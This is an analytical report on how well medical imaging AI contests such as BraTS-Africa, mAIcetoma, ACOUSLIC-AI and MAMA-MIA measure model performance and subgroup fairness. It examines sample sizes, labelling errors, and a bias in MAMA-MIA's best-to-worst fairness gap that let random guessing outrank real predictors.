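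The system scored below 0.5 for nine of the 95 African patients, a failure rate of 9% (95% Wilson interval 5% to 17%). It found no tumour in three of those nine. No standard or Spanish patient scored below 0.5, but the Spanish group had only 39 patients, so the data are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9% in that group.

When the researchers supplied the correct boxes, the second program scored above 0.5 for every patient. Its average was only 0.02 lower on the African scans than on the standard ones, which could be chance. The main fault was therefore in finding the tumour. The nine patients tended to have low FLAIR contrast, and some scans seemed to cut off part of the brain. Four of the tumours were low in the brain near the midline, and an automatic check found no tumours there in the detector's 258 training patients.

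A developer could act on these findings, for example by adding scans of tumours in that position to the training data. Kaşkaya and Şen also devised a warning that flags a patient when the detector finds tumour on too few consecutive slices. It caught eight of the nine failures and raised nine false alarms, but they designed it after seeing the failures, so it needs to be tested on new patients.

The second system does not use a detector. After the researchers removed stray fragments from its outlines, it scored 0.92 on the standard patients and 0.89 on the African ones. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, reports a similar loss of 3% to 5% for models trained mainly on North American and European data. Both systems scored lower on the African scans, but the first would be far more dangerous to use without a doctor checking each outline.

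However, Amod and colleagues cite an entry to BraTS 2022 that did better on African scans than on standard ones, even though the contest had not yet supplied any African training scans. It reached a Dice score of 0.97 for the whole tumour on a small African test set and 0.93 on standard validation patients. Human experts agree with one another at only about 0.85 on this region, so 0.97 is suspiciously high. The entry combined nnU-Net and DeepScan with a third algorithm, and the organisers used nnU-Net and DeepScan to draft the African labels in 2023. If they labelled the 2022 test set in the same way, the score may be high partly because the entry used the same algorithms that drafted the labels.

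BraTS has since created BraTS-GoAT, a contest that directly tests whether algorithms work on kinds of patients absent from their training data. In *Assessing nnU-Net Generalization across Brain Tumor Populations in BraTS-GoAT 2026*, Kirscher, Metzger and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,351 cases of adult glioma, meningioma and brain metastases. The model's average score was 0.906 on 271 held-out cases from these groups and 0.831 on 450 validation cases that also included African gliomas and children's brain tumours.

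Readers cannot attribute the drop to the African patients, because the organisers did not disclose which population each case came from. Much of the drop might come from the children's tumours, which often look quite different from adult ones, or from a different mix of the familiar tumours. The organisers know the populations, so they could publish the African score separately without collecting more scans.

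### Foundation models on African brain scans

Foundation models are large models that developers pre-train on varied data and then adapt to many tasks. In July 2026, Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues tested four of them in *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?* They also tested a U-Net, a common type of outlining model, which they trained from scratch.

They used all 146 patients in the African dataset and a random sample of 150 from a Dutch glioma dataset. Matching the sizes matters because a model trained on more scans will usually do better wherever those scans come from. The table gives Dice scores for the whole tumour when the models saw only the FLAIR scan:

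| Model | African scans | Dutch scans |
|---|---|---|
| MedSAM2 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Medical-SAM2 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| BrainIAC | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 3DINO | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| U-Net trained from scratch | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Some models scored higher on the African patients and others on the Dutch patients. The U-Net's score depended more on the amount of training data than on the patients' country. Adding 625 Dutch scans to its training set raised its score on Dutch patients from 0.62 to 0.82. Mouheb and colleagues concluded that most of the models had no inherent bias against the African patients.

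These results make a large, general drop in performance on African scans unlikely, but a particular model may still do worse on them. Medical-SAM2 scored 0.13 lower on the African scans, and MedSAM2's slightly better performance there would not help a hospital that chose Medical-SAM2. The two groups of patients also had different diseases, since the African set included 51 tumours that were not gliomas.

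The researchers gave MedSAM2 and Medical-SAM2 a box marking the tumour's location, taken from the correct outline, which a hospital could not supply. Kaşkaya and Şen's two-step system failed mainly at finding the tumour, and it also did well when given the correct box. MedSAM2's score of 0.86 therefore shows that it can outline an African patient's tumour after someone has located it.

The other three models received no box. Instead, the researchers trained them on half of each dataset, one dataset at a time, and tested them on the other half. For BrainIAC and 3DINO, they trained only the part that draws the outline. These scores measure how well each model learns from about 75 local scans, not how well a model trained entirely on Dutch patients would work in a Nigerian hospital.

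Mouheb and colleagues also tested whether the models could distinguish people with dementia from healthy people, using scans of 50 Nigerians and 97 Americans. BrainIAC did best on the Nigerian scans, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.81 on the American ones. MedSAM2 did worse on the Nigerian scans (0.66) than on the American ones (0.73). The Nigerian patients with dementia differed greatly in age from the healthy group, so a model could have scored well by recognising older brains. The high Nigerian scores therefore don't prove that the models can detect dementia in Nigeria.

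### What the African ranking can measure

Teams in BraTS-Africa received African scans to train on and could add public scans or scans from their own institutions, so the ranking measures how well they adapted an algorithm to the region. The ranking is useful to a hospital with a few dozen labelled scans and the staff to fine-tune a model, but measuring how often an unadapted product fails requires a different test.

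The organisers could make this comparison with little extra work, because teams in the main adult glioma contest also submit containers. They could run the best of those on the African test patients and publish the scores beside the results for standard patients. They would need to check that none of the teams had trained on African scans.

Even that test would not show the cause of a gap, because the African patients differ from the standard ones in several ways at once, including their scanners, the stage of their disease and possibly how annotators drew the outlines. The Spanish hospital in Kaşkaya and Şen's study is a partial control. It also used 1.5-tesla scanners, with FLAIR slices up to 4 mm thick, yet the two-step system did about as well there as on standard scans. Field strength and slice thickness are therefore unlikely to explain the African failures on their own, but poor contrast,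 unusual tumour positions and different labelling remain possible causes.

Researchers could separate some of these causes by scanning the same Nigerian patients on two machines, or by degrading standard scans until they resemble the African ones. If a model then failed on the degraded scans as often as on the African ones, image quality would be the likely cause. To check the labelling, the same annotators would have to outline both sets of scans by the same rules.

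The cause matters mainly to the developer, because the remedies differ. Low contrast might require a better scanning protocol or training on degraded images, while unfamiliar tumours require data from more patients who have them.

The data are even less suited to finding differences in model performance among African patients. The public release omits age and sex, and the 2024 design document lists no patient information among the material for teams. Scanner details are also unavailable for individual patients. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether a model misses more tumours in older women, or in patients from the hospital with the oldest scanner. The centres presumably still have this information in their records, so the organisers could publish results by group.

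### Publishing the labelled scans

African researchers had no public, annotated brain scans from their own region, and Adewole and colleagues saw a pressing need for images that represent ordinary care there. RSNA's *Africa Neuroimaging Archive (AfNiA)* describes a wider project to publish annotated brain scans so developers can build tools that work in sub-Saharan Africa. The Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets, supported both the archive's brain-tumour release and the contest.

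Some evidence suggests that access helps. The organisers ran a training programme and planned extra prizes for African teams. Amod and colleagues, most of them from South African universities, took part in the programme and came second worldwide using scans the contest supplied. DQBM notes that computing resources remain unequal, and this hampered the team's experiment, but the team could not have competed without the scans.

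A drawback of publishing the 95 labelled gliomas is that later models may have trained on them, which would make them less reliable for auditing. Kaşkaya and Şen could not establish whether the pre-training data for MedSAM3, the basis of their second system, included BraTS-Africa. They could still draw conclusions about the detector, because they had trained it themselves. A hospital testing a commercial product would have to rely on the vendor to say whether the product had trained on these scans.

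If the organisers did keep 20 test patients secret, those patients are still valuable, but they are too few to measure a model's performance precisely. If lesion-wise scores vary as much as they did for the 2023 runner-up, the average Dice score of 20 patients has a margin of error of about ±0.10, so a model with a true average of 0.85 could easily score 0.78. If a model fails on 9% of patients, as the two-step system did, a sample of 20 has about a 15% chance of including no failures.

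The organisers could release older cases for training and reserve scans from new patients for a closed test set, if they can keep finding money to collect new scans, perhaps through prizes for datasets. They could also keep the test scans in the hospitals and send the algorithms there, as in a federated brain-tumour contest.

Keeping more scans in the hospitals would also suit patients who never agreed to publication. The organisers collected the scans from past care and decided that asking for consent was not feasible, although ethics boards in Nigeria and Canada approved the study. They planned to publish the images under a licence that lets anyone copy and reuse them with attribution, including commercially. According to RSNA's record of the archive, rules for ethical access are still being developed, in place of data-protection provisions specific to the region. Later rules can apply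 to new scans, but copies that developers have already downloaded cannot be recalled.

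## Contests organised around local data collection

BraTS-Africa added Nigerian patients to an existing contest series. Other organisers have built contests around a disease or scanning method that matters mainly in poorer regions. A group of researchers has also proposed a contest in which African hospitals would compete by submitting data.

### Mycetoma images from Khartoum

Mycetoma is a slow infection, caused by bacteria or fungi, that destroys soft tissue, bones and joints and can end in amputation. Doctors treat the bacterial form with antibiotics, but the fungal form often needs antifungal drugs or surgery, so confusing the two leads to the wrong treatment. In both forms the organisms clump into grains, which a pathologist looks for in stained tissue under a microscope. In many affected regions this is the only diagnostic test doctors have, and few pathologists can do it well.

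The mAIcetoma challenge, held with the MICCAI conference in 2024, had one task for outlining mycetoma grains and another for identifying the form of the disease. All the tissue came from surgical biopsies taken over about five years at the Mycetoma Research Centre in Khartoum, Sudan, according to *AI for Mycetoma Diagnosis in Histopathological Images* (Omar Ali, Alhesseen and colleagues, 2025). The organisers photographed the stained tissue through a microscope, about six times per patient. They now give the total as 766 images from 127 patients, down from 864 images and 142 patients in an earlier version of their report.

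The data page of the Mycetoma MicroImage Challenge gives the split as 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The organisers kept all of a patient's images in the same set, so no test patient's images were used for training or validation. Omar Ali and colleagues give the number of test images as 82, but one team counted 167. The organisers probably scored 146, because the published scores for naming the disease work out as exact fractions of 146 images, 88 of one form and 58 of the other.

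Teams from 16 countries registered, 34 in all. Five finished, two from the United States and one each from Britain, China and Spain:

| Team | Images with the correct form, out of 146 | Accuracy | Dice score for grains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrian Galdran | 142 | 97.3% | 0.88 |
| Macaroon | 139 | 95.2% | 0.84 |
| Minions | 138 | 94.5% | 0.84 |
| VSI | 134 | 91.8% | 0.83 |
| Tiger | 127 | 87.0% | 0.86 |

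Seventeen of the Tiger algorithm's 19 errors were on the same form of the disease. If a clinic used the algorithm, most of the patients who received the wrong treatment would have that form.

The winner's 97.3% is less precise than it looks. If the 146 images were independent, the 95% Wilson interval would be 93% to 99%. But the images probably came from only about 25 patients, and an algorithm that misreads one image of a patient is likely to misread the others. An algorithm that classified 24 of 25 patients correctly would have an interval of 80% to 99%.

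The outlining results appear to contain a labelling mistake. Omar Ali and colleagues report that the winner had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 89%, and classified 98% of all pixels correctly. These figures are consistent only if about nine-tenths of the pixels belong to the positive class. Grains fill only a small part of an image, as the Macaroon team noticed, so the organisers seem to have counted the background as positive. If so, the winner found 89% of the grain pixels, not 99%.

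### What the mycetoma data leave out

A single pathologist annotated the images, which Omar Ali and colleagues name as a limitation. Without a second reader, nobody can tell how often two pathologists would disagree on these images, or whether an algorithm with 97% accuracy does better or worse than a typical pathologist. In the Indian prostate study, agreement depended heavily on which two pathologists graded the slides.

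Some of the labels were also faulty. Two teams found duplicate images with different outlines, and one of these teams, Minions, also found large grains with no outline. When Minions merged the duplicates and removed the worst cases, its Dice score on the validation images rose from 0.78 to 0.83. Teams could not see the test labels, so any similar faults there probably remained. An algorithm would then have lost points for outlining a grain that the pathologist had missed.

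The organisers also note that staining varied, that all the data came from one centre, and that the dataset lacks clinical and demographic information. They want future versions to include diseases that look like mycetoma under the microscope. The lack of such cases may be the most important gap for a rural clinic. Every patient in the dataset had mycetoma, so the contest could not measure how often an algorithm would mistake another disease for it.

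### Why one population cannot reveal a gap

The contest measured how accurately algorithms identify the type of mycetoma in patients treated in Khartoum. It could not show whether they perform worse for Sudanese patients than for others, because the test set included only Sudanese patients. The results also don't show how accurate the winning algorithm would be in other countries where mycetoma is common.

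Even with comparable images from that country, researchers would have to allow for differences in the organisms. More than 70 species cause mycetoma, so an algorithm could do worse in the second country simply because its training images did not include the species common there.

A dataset from one population can still reveal gaps in a model's performance within that population. If the organisers added each patient's sex, anyone could compare performance on men and women, although 25 test patients would be far too few for a useful answer.

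The centre in Khartoum does not need a comparison with other countries to decide whether to use an algorithm. A village clinic in Sudan should be more cautious, because the test patients all had surgery at a specialist centre, and people who come to a village clinic may have smaller, earlier lesions.

The organisers have put the dataset in two public repositories, so unless they withheld the test labels, the centre would need data from new patients to audit later models.

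### Fetal ultrasound by beginners

ACOUSLIC-AI, another MICCAI 2024 contest, kept its test patients' data secret. Its organisers, from Radboud University Medical Center and the company Delft Imaging Systems, wanted algorithms that measure a fetus's abdominal circumference, because a small abdomen can be a sign that the fetus is not growing properly.

Normally a trained sonographer moves the probe until the right cross-section appears on the screen. ACOUSLIC-AI used "blind sweeps", which do not need this skill. According to the contest's data page, people with one hour of training followed smartphone instructions to move a cheap probe over the mother's abdomen in six set sweeps, three upwards and three from left to right, without seeing the images. The algorithm then had to choose the best of 840 frames and outline the fetal abdomen in it.

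Teams trained their algorithms on 300 cases from three health units in Sierra Leone. Of the 290 test cases, 190 came from two health units in Tanzania and 100 from Radboud's hospital in the Netherlands, so the test was external validation for any algorithm trained only on the contest's data. The test labels were better than the training labels because a radiologist in training drew them and a sonographer with 37 years' experience corrected them, whereas the readers of the training cases had had only 20 hours of training.

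Sixteen teams took part in the ACOUSLIC-AI challenge and six entered the final test, according to *ACOUSLIC-AI challenge report* (Sappia, de Korte and colleagues, 2025). The report compares the three best algorithms with clinical measurements using limits of agreement, the range that contains about 95% of the differences between two sets of measurements. One algorithm's limits were similar to those between human experts in earlier studies.

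The contest described in *Abdominal Circumference Operator-agnostic UltraSound measurement in Low-Income Countries using Artificial Intelligence* probably provides better evidence about Dutch women than about Tanzanian women. The organisers set aside the 100 Dutch cases for the comparison with clinical measurements, because an expert had also scanned those women in the usual way. They could compare the algorithms' choice of frame and outlines between the two countries, but medical students who probably already knew something about ultrasound had done the Dutch sweeps. Any difference between the countries might therefore come from the operators' experience.

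The organisers also planned to leave out scans of poor quality and cases in which no frame was good enough to measure. They had too few cases without a usable frame to train algorithms on, which is a fair reason to exclude them from the training set. But if the test set excludes them too, the results won't show how often a beginner's sweep produces no measurement, which a clinic needs to know. If that happened to one woman in five, an algorithm could score perfectly in the contest and still be unable to measure those women's scans in the clinic.

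An auditor should not use this test set for products from Delft Imaging Systems, the contest's sponsor, because the design document gave the company's employees access to the test labels. It is still a valuable secret test set for other developers' models, but the organisers say they cannot share it for ethical and proprietary reasons. *Anatomy-Guided Foundation Model Adaptation with Within-Case Prototype Supervision for Standard Plane Detection* (2026), for example, got round this by splitting the 300 public cases into groups of 210, 45 and 45 and reporting results on held-out cases from that split. All of those cases came from the three units in Sierra Leone, so the results are not external validation.

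### A contest for datasets

Both contests relied on institutions that were already collecting images. In *Themed Challenges to Solve Data Scarcity in Africa*, Yakubu, Anazodo and colleagues (2025) propose a contest to encourage others to start. Clinicians in Africa would submit datasets of scans on a chosen brain disease, and the best-curated datasets would win prizes. Maruf Adewole, a co-author of the paper, also helped to organise BraTS-Africa.

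Judges would reward diversity, good descriptions of patients' demographics, and careful checking of annotations. Yakubu and colleagues do not say how large the prizes would be. They expect clinicians to have other reasons to enter, including co-authorship of research papers, new skills, and the prospect of AI tools that work better for their own patients.

Entrants would have to share their data, meet standards for quality and completeness, publish their annotation rules, and remove anything that could identify a patient. An ethics board or similar body would have to approve the sharing. Yakubu and colleagues also want entrants to show that they comply with privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR and the US law HIPAA. African hospitals would also have to comply with their own countries' laws. The researchers warn that approval procedures vary widely between regions and institutions and can delay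 or block a project.

Equipment is a more basic obstacle. Private clinics run nearly all the imaging facilities, power cuts cause MRI scanners to break down, and many sites have no central digital archive. Where the internet is slow or unreliable, Yakubu and colleagues suggest local servers or portable drives. RSNA's record of the Africa Neuroimaging Archive describes a transfer process that already includes clinics with no internet, so poor connectivity seems manageable.

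Trust may take longer to build. Outside researchers have to convince hospitals that they care about local needs, and hospitals sometimes expect far more money than the researchers have. A contest with published rules and prizes could at least show hospitals what they stand to gain.

But prizes are awarded only to the winners, after the work is done. A clinic that cannot repair its scanner or spare a radiologist for a month is unlikely to risk entering. Most entries would probably come from well-equipped hospitals, whose scans are the least likely to make a model fail. Yakubu and colleagues hope for sponsorship from professional societies. Money paid in advance to poorer clinics would help an audit more than bigger prizes would.

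### Turning the entries into audit data

Yakubu and colleagues require sharing because they want developers to train models on African scans, whereas an audit needs a held-out test set.

The organisers could meet both needs by reserving part of each dataset. Each hospital would submit all its cases, and the organisers would pick a fifth of the patients at random, keep their scans secret and publish the rest. The organisers should make the selection, because a hospital might otherwise publish its best scans and reserve its worst, or the reverse. Judges would assess the whole dataset, so a hospital would lose nothing by having some of it reserved. The hospital would still have its own copies of the reserved scans, so it would have to agree not to train models on them or pass them to a developer.

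A fifth of one hospital's 200 patients is only 40 people, but ten such hospitals would supply 400. If 30% of them had the disease, the pooled set would include 120 positive cases, more than the 86 needed to check a model's sensitivity against a fixed 90% standard. Each hospital would still have only 12 positive cases, so the result would describe the ten hospitals as a group. Pooling also works only if all of them collect scans of the same disease in a similar way, which the organisers of a themed contest could require.

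The proposal also accepts unlabelled scans, so that clinics with less expertise can take part. Nobody can score a model's diagnoses without labels, but the organisers could have experts label only the reserved scans, which in the example above means 400 instead of 2,000. The money saved could pay for a second reader, and the same labelling rules would apply to every hospital's scans. This might produce a better test set than if ten hospitals each used their own rules.

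The prizes are harder to reconcile with an audit. If judges reward complete, well-annotated data, clinicians have a reason to leave out blurred scans, patients whose age is missing and tumours on which two radiologists disagree. According to RSNA's record, many brain scans from sub-Saharan Africa have poor contrast, low resolution and noise. In Kaşkaya and Şen's test on Nigerian patients, the scans on which the two-step system failed tended to have low contrast. If the hospitals had entered their data in such a contest, they might have left out many of those scans before anyone tested a model.

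Suppose a hospital has 200 patients with a brain tumour, 160 with clear scans and 40 with poor ones. A model detects 95% of the tumours on the clear scans and 60% on the poor ones, or 88% overall. If the hospital submits only the clear scans, an auditor who requires 90% detection will measure 95% and wrongly pass the model.

Judges could remove the temptation to submit only good scans by giving points for completeness. A hospital would submit scans from every eligible patient in a fixed period, list any patients it left out and explain why. The judges could then compare the total with the scanner's records. They could also ask for a quality rating for each scan, without deducting points for poor ones, so that an auditor could see how much worse a model performs on poor scans.

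Contest organisers have recruited patients this way before. *Accelerating cough-based algorithms for pulmonary tuberculosis screening* describes a contest to detect tuberculosis from recorded coughs. The data came from 2,143 adults enrolled consecutively at outpatient clinics in seven countries, four of them African. The organisers randomly assigned half the data to the test set. Recording coughs on a smartphone is much cheaper than MRI, but a radiology department could do something similar with its existing scans by including every eligible patient between two dates, as the researchers in Erbil did with prostate biopsies.

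The prize for diversity might lead a hospital to add extra patients from small ethnic groups. This would help an auditor measure performance in those groups, but average performance overall would no longer represent the hospital's patients. The auditor could correct the average by reweighting the groups if the hospital recorded how it chose the patients.

### Similar schemes up to late 2026

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have run the contest that Yakubu and colleagues propose. The closest equivalents are schemes that reward researchers for publishing datasets.

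MICCAI has held Open Data sessions at its conference since 2024. The first had talks on seven new datasets, just over half of them with African data, according to MICCAI's *Open Data Initiative Unlocking Medical Machine Learning*. For the second, MICCAI (2025) particularly sought data from South-East Asia, and invited successful authors to give a talk and submit to a journal. The journal's special issue for these sessions includes a paper on the mycetoma dataset.

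In 2026 MICCAI added a competition for small grants to prepare, annotate and publish datasets. Its *Open Data Micro-Grant Call (Health Equity Award)* offered four grants of $650 and four of $1,200. MICCAI's *Open Data Micro-Grants 2026* (2026) reports that the call drew 38 proposals, 22 of them involving data from low- and middle-income countries, and that all eight grants were awarded. Even small grants seem to attract interest, since there were nearly five proposals for each one.

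These grants share two problems with the proposed prizes. MICCAI pays only after a team has submitted a paper describing its dataset, so a poor clinic has to find the money for annotation first. MICCAI also requires unrestricted public access to the dataset, so the team can't keep any of the funded data secret. It could still hold back data from other patients at the same hospital, but would have to pay for the labels itself. In *2026 Projects*, MICCAI promises help with infrastructure, legal and ethical constraints, and lack of expertise, which addresses the obstacles in Yakubu and colleagues' paper more directly than a prize would.

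*African Datasets*, a call for entries from the African machine-learning organisation Deep Learning Indaba, comes closer to a contest with prizes. It invited entries for the organisation's 2026 meeting in Nigeria and listed awards such as best dataset for social impact and best student dataset. Medical imaging was one of many eligible subjects, alongside languages, farming and transport, and no listed award was specifically for demographic description or annotation quality. But entrants could choose a restricted licence or share their data only on request, so a hospital could compete for an award and still control which developers saw its scans.

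## MAMA-MIA: a breast MRI contest that scored subgroup gaps

MAMA-MIA, a breast MRI contest held with the MICCAI conference in 2025, is the first contest described here that counted subgroup gaps in its ranking. Half of an entry's score depended on how evenly the algorithm worked across women of different ages, menopausal statuses and breast densities. *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results. On one of the two tasks, a program that guessed at random finished fourth, ahead of the entry that predicted best.

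### Patients, tasks and submission limits

Many women with breast cancer have chemotherapy to shrink the tumour before surgery. Some are complete responders, meaning the pathologist finds no cancer left in the tissue the surgeon removes. The contest's first task was to outline the main tumour on an MRI scan taken before chemotherapy. The second was to predict from the same scan whether the woman would be a complete responder.

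Teams trained their algorithms on 1,506 patients from 25 US institutions and could add other public datasets. The organisers evaluated the algorithms on 574 patients from three European hospitals: 312 from Barcelona, 232 from Kaunas in Lithuania and 30 from Gdańsk in Poland. They used 58 of these patients for validation and 516 for the final test. The final test was external validation for any algorithm trained on the contest's data. The leaderboards list 21 teams, of which 20 entered the outlining task and 14 the prediction task, but the March 2026 version of the paper gives the total as 26.

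The organisers chose age, menopausal status and breast density because breast imaging tends to work unevenly across them. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) explains that younger women usually have denser breasts, which can hide the edge of a tumour from both radiologists and algorithms. The organisers named the three attributes in their proposal, *Advancing Generalizability and Fairness in Breast MRI Tumour Segmentation*, before the contest began, so they could not pick them to suit the results.

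The score did not account for ethnicity or income. The US training data do record ethnicity. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) reports that 74.9% of the women were Caucasian, 16.0% African-American and 5.7% Asian. A team could therefore have checked its algorithm for ethnic gaps during development, but would have gained no points by closing one. A hospital cannot use the MAMA-MIA ranking to judge how well an algorithm works for Black women, or for women who reach care late because they are poor.

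Teams submitted code, and the organisers ran it on the hidden scans. To limit overfitting, each team could make one validation submission a day, up to 15 in total, followed by a single submission to the final test.

Allowing only one test submission mattered more than capping validation submissions at 15. The validation set contained only about 16 complete responders, so luck strongly affected validation scores. If a team had submitted 15 programs that guessed at random, the best would typically have had a performance score of about 0.63 on the validation patients, compared with an expected 0.50 for guessing. The same program would have scored about 0.50 on the test patients, and the team could not have tried again. Repeated submissions can distort scores more on a leaderboard that allows many tries at the same test cases.

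The validation set was even less useful for tuning fairness. About five of its 58 women were under 40, and probably only one or two of those were complete responders. Teams that used validation fairness scores to choose between two versions of their algorithm were therefore choosing largely by chance.

### How the organisers calculated fairness

The combined score was the average of a performance score and a fairness score:

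combined = ½ × performance + ½ × fairness

Outlining performance was the average of the mean Dice score and a distance score, calculated as 1 − (mean Hausdorff distance / 150 mm), so a smaller distance gave a higher score. An algorithm that drew no outline for a patient received a Dice score of 0 and a distance of 150 mm.

To calculate fairness, the organisers measured the gaps between groups for one attribute at a time. For age, they calculated the mean Dice score in each of five groups, from women under 40 to women over 70, and subtracted the lowest mean from the highest. They did the same with the scaled distance and averaged the two gaps. They repeated this for menopausal status (two groups) and breast density (four groups). Fairness was 1 minus the average gap for the three attributes.

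For prediction, performance was the average of sensitivity and specificity, known as balanced accuracy. Sensitivity here is the share of complete responders whom the algorithm identifies. The gap for each attribute was the sum of two differences:

gap = (highest − lowest sensitivity) + (highest − lowest false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of women without a complete response whom the algorithm predicts will have one. Fairness was again 1 minus the average gap across the three attributes.

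Garrucho and colleagues wanted teams to aim for consistent results across groups as well as a high average. They describe the equal weights as a neutral starting point and acknowledge that how much fairness should count is a value judgement. They withheld each patient's age and menopausal status from the algorithms during testing so that predictions would use only the images.

### Outlining tumours

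Twelve teams ranked above the organisers' baseline, a standard outlining program called nnU-Net, trained on the contest's data. Garrucho and colleagues report that all 12 beat it on both performance and fairness, but their leaderboard shows that only 11 did. The sixth-placed team, HWT@YCH, had a lower fairness score than the baseline (0.934 against 0.937).

| Entry | Rank | Dice score | Mean Hausdorff distance | Performance | Fairness |
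|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIC | 1 | 0.74 | 15 mm | 0.819 | 0.953 |
| FME | 2 | 0.71 | 15 mm | 0.807 | 0.957 |
| AIH-MAMA | 5 | 0.69 | 19 mm | 0.782 | 0.953 |
| Baseline | 13 | 0.69 | 37 mm | 0.721 | 0.937 |
| BWS-KNU | 20 | 0.46 | 64 mm | 0.513 | 0.938 |

Performance largely decided this ranking because it varied much more across the entries (0.43 to 0.82) than fairness did (0.89 to 0.96). BWS-KNU had a far lower Dice score than the baseline but matched it on fairness, so a high fairness score did not mean that any group of women received good outlines.

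AIH-MAMA was the only team in the top five that explicitly trained its algorithm to narrow subgroup gaps. It gave extra weight to patients from groups on which the algorithm was doing badly, and won the University of Barcelona's €300 prize for the best paper on generalisability and fairness. Its fairness score was 0.9532, compared with 0.9531 for MIC, which had instead pre-trained its algorithm on 4,799 public breast scans. The contest therefore gives no evidence that training for fairness made the outlines fairer than general robustness measures did.

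Garrucho and colleagues found no systematic differences in Dice score by age, menopausal status or breast density. This is only mildly reassuring about younger women, because Parikh and colleagues found evidence of an age gap in the US data. They examined automated outlines that the organisers had published with the training scans, and the average Dice score was 0.81 for women under 40 and 0.86 for women over 55. To test whether a shortage of young patients caused the gap, they trained a new model on equal numbers of young, middle-aged and older women, but a gap of 0.04 remained.

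The European test set had about 45 women under 40. If Dice scores varied as much between patients there as they did in the US data, the contest had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a Dice gap of 0.05 between age groups.

Parikh and colleagues also compared how often each ethnic group received a good outline, defined as one with a Dice score in the top quarter. The difference was 3 percentage points across the whole dataset but 10 points within I-SPY2, the largest of the four US cohorts. They conclude that pooling the cohorts hid the problem. Some of the increase could be chance, because I-SPY2 contains fewer women from the smaller ethnic groups than the full dataset does. But the finding is reason enough to record ethnicity in the test set too.

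Tumour size made much more difference than any of the scored attributes. Garrucho and colleagues found that the five best teams had an average Dice score 0.38 higher than the five worst on the smallest fifth of tumours, but only 0.12 higher on the largest fifth. Even the best teams scored lower on small tumours. Kaunas and Barcelona had more small tumours than Gdańsk, and lower average scores.

Part of this arises because segmentation errors lower the Dice score more for small structures, so an auditor comparing two groups of women should compare tumours of similar size.

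### Predicting response to chemotherapy

The second task went badly for everyone. The baseline was a program that labelled each woman at random, and only three of the 14 teams finished above it:

| Entry | Rank | Performance | Average gap | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pimed-lab | 1 | 0.4964 | 0.1150 | 0.6907 |
| FME | 2 | 0.5405 | 0.2121 | 0.6642 |
| AI Strollers | 3 | 0.5263 | 0.2013 | 0.6625 |
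| Random baseline | 4 | 0.5042 | 0.2179 | 0.6431 |
| PM | 13 | 0.5580 | 0.3867 | 0.5856 |

PM would have come first if the organisers had ranked entries by predictive performance alone. Its combined score, the average of 0.5580 and 1 − 0.3867, was about 0.586, which put it nine places below random guessing.

Even PM may have done no better than chance. It was the only team whose performance differed significantly from chance (*p* = 0.014), but if all 14 teams had been guessing, at least one would have done this well about 18% of the time. No entry reached an AUC above 0.57. Garrucho and colleagues conclude that scans taken before treatment are not enough, and that future algorithms will probably also need data on the tumour's molecular subtype and the drugs the patient will receive.

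The winner, pimed-lab, did slightly worse than chance. It identified only 1% of complete responders, or one or two of about 144 women. An algorithm that predicts "no complete response" for nearly everyone has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate close to zero in every group, so neither rate can differ much between groups.

The organisers disqualified any entry that gave every patient the same prediction. Such an entry would have scored 0.5 for performance and 1 for fairness, and its combined score of 0.75 would have beaten every team. But an entry that classed one woman as a responder and all the others as non-responders would have been valid and still scored almost 0.75.

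The ranking also depended heavily on the weights. If performance had counted for 60% of the score instead of 50%, six of the 15 places would have changed, and at 80%, 13 would have. But for outlining, the same three teams stayed on top however much weight moved from fairness to performance. The choice of weights matters most when the algorithms hardly work, and in that case fairness between groups is least important to patients.

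### Why random guessing appears unfair

The organisers measured a subgroup gap of 0.2179 for their random baseline, although a program that tosses a coin for each woman has no true gap. Over many patients, it would identify half of the complete responders in every group and wrongly label half of the other women as complete responders.

For example, 50 of the 574 European patients were women under 40, so about 45 were in the test set. Of the 574, 160 (28%) were complete responders. If women under 40 responded at that rate, about 13 of those in the test set were complete responders. Coin flips would correctly identify six or seven of the 13 on average, but about 27% of the time they would identify either four or fewer (a sensitivity of at most 31%) or nine or more (at least 69%).

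The other four age groups had roughly 27 to 39 complete responders each, so their results would also vary by chance, though less. The organisers then subtracted the lowest of the five sensitivities from the highest. The result can never be negative, so chance errors do not cancel out as they do in an ordinary average. For a program with no true gap between age groups, a rough calculation from the group sizes gives an expected gap of 23 percentage points in sensitivity and 15 points in the false-positive rate. The contest's formula adds the two, which gives 0.38.

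The same calculation gives 0.11 for menopausal status, which has two large groups. The average for the two attributes is about 0.25. Breast density has four groups, and its value would probably fall between the other two. The baseline's 0.2179 is therefore about equal to, or slightly below, what coin-tossing should produce on these patients.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that measures summarising gaps across many groups are generally biased in the statistical sense of being too high or too low on average. In their simulations of 5,000 people divided into between five and 150 groups, the best-to-worst gap and the five other measures they tried were all too large on average. The error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. An auditor who compares five age groups and two menopausal groups will therefore tend to find more unfairness by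 age, even if the algorithm is equally fair on both.

The usual way of putting an interval around a gap inflates the gap a second time. An auditor draws many new samples from the test patients, recalculates the gap in each, and reports the range that covers the middle 95%. This resampling adds more chance variation to what is already in the data. Lum and colleagues tested such intervals on a related measure, the variance between groups. When there were no true differences, none of the 1,000 uncorrected intervals contained the true value. Garrucho and colleagues' interval for the random baseline runs from 0.24 to 0.57, entirely above the measured gap of 0.2179, as one would expect if they resampled the patients in this way.

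Chance distorts the ranking because it adds most to the measured gap of a program that selects about half the women and almost nothing to that of one that selects hardly any. Suppose an algorithm had a sensitivity and a specificity of 70% in every group, which would make it perfectly fair and far better than anything in the contest. Chance would still give it a measured gap of about 0.23 and a combined score of about 0.74, so it would probably rank below a program that selected one woman and rejected the rest.

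Chance affected the outlining scores too, though less. If Dice scores varied as much as they did in the US data, an algorithm that outlined tumours equally well at every age would still show, by chance, a gap of about 0.05 between the best and worst of the five age groups. MIC's average gap was 0.047, so the small differences in fairness among the leading teams may also be due to chance.

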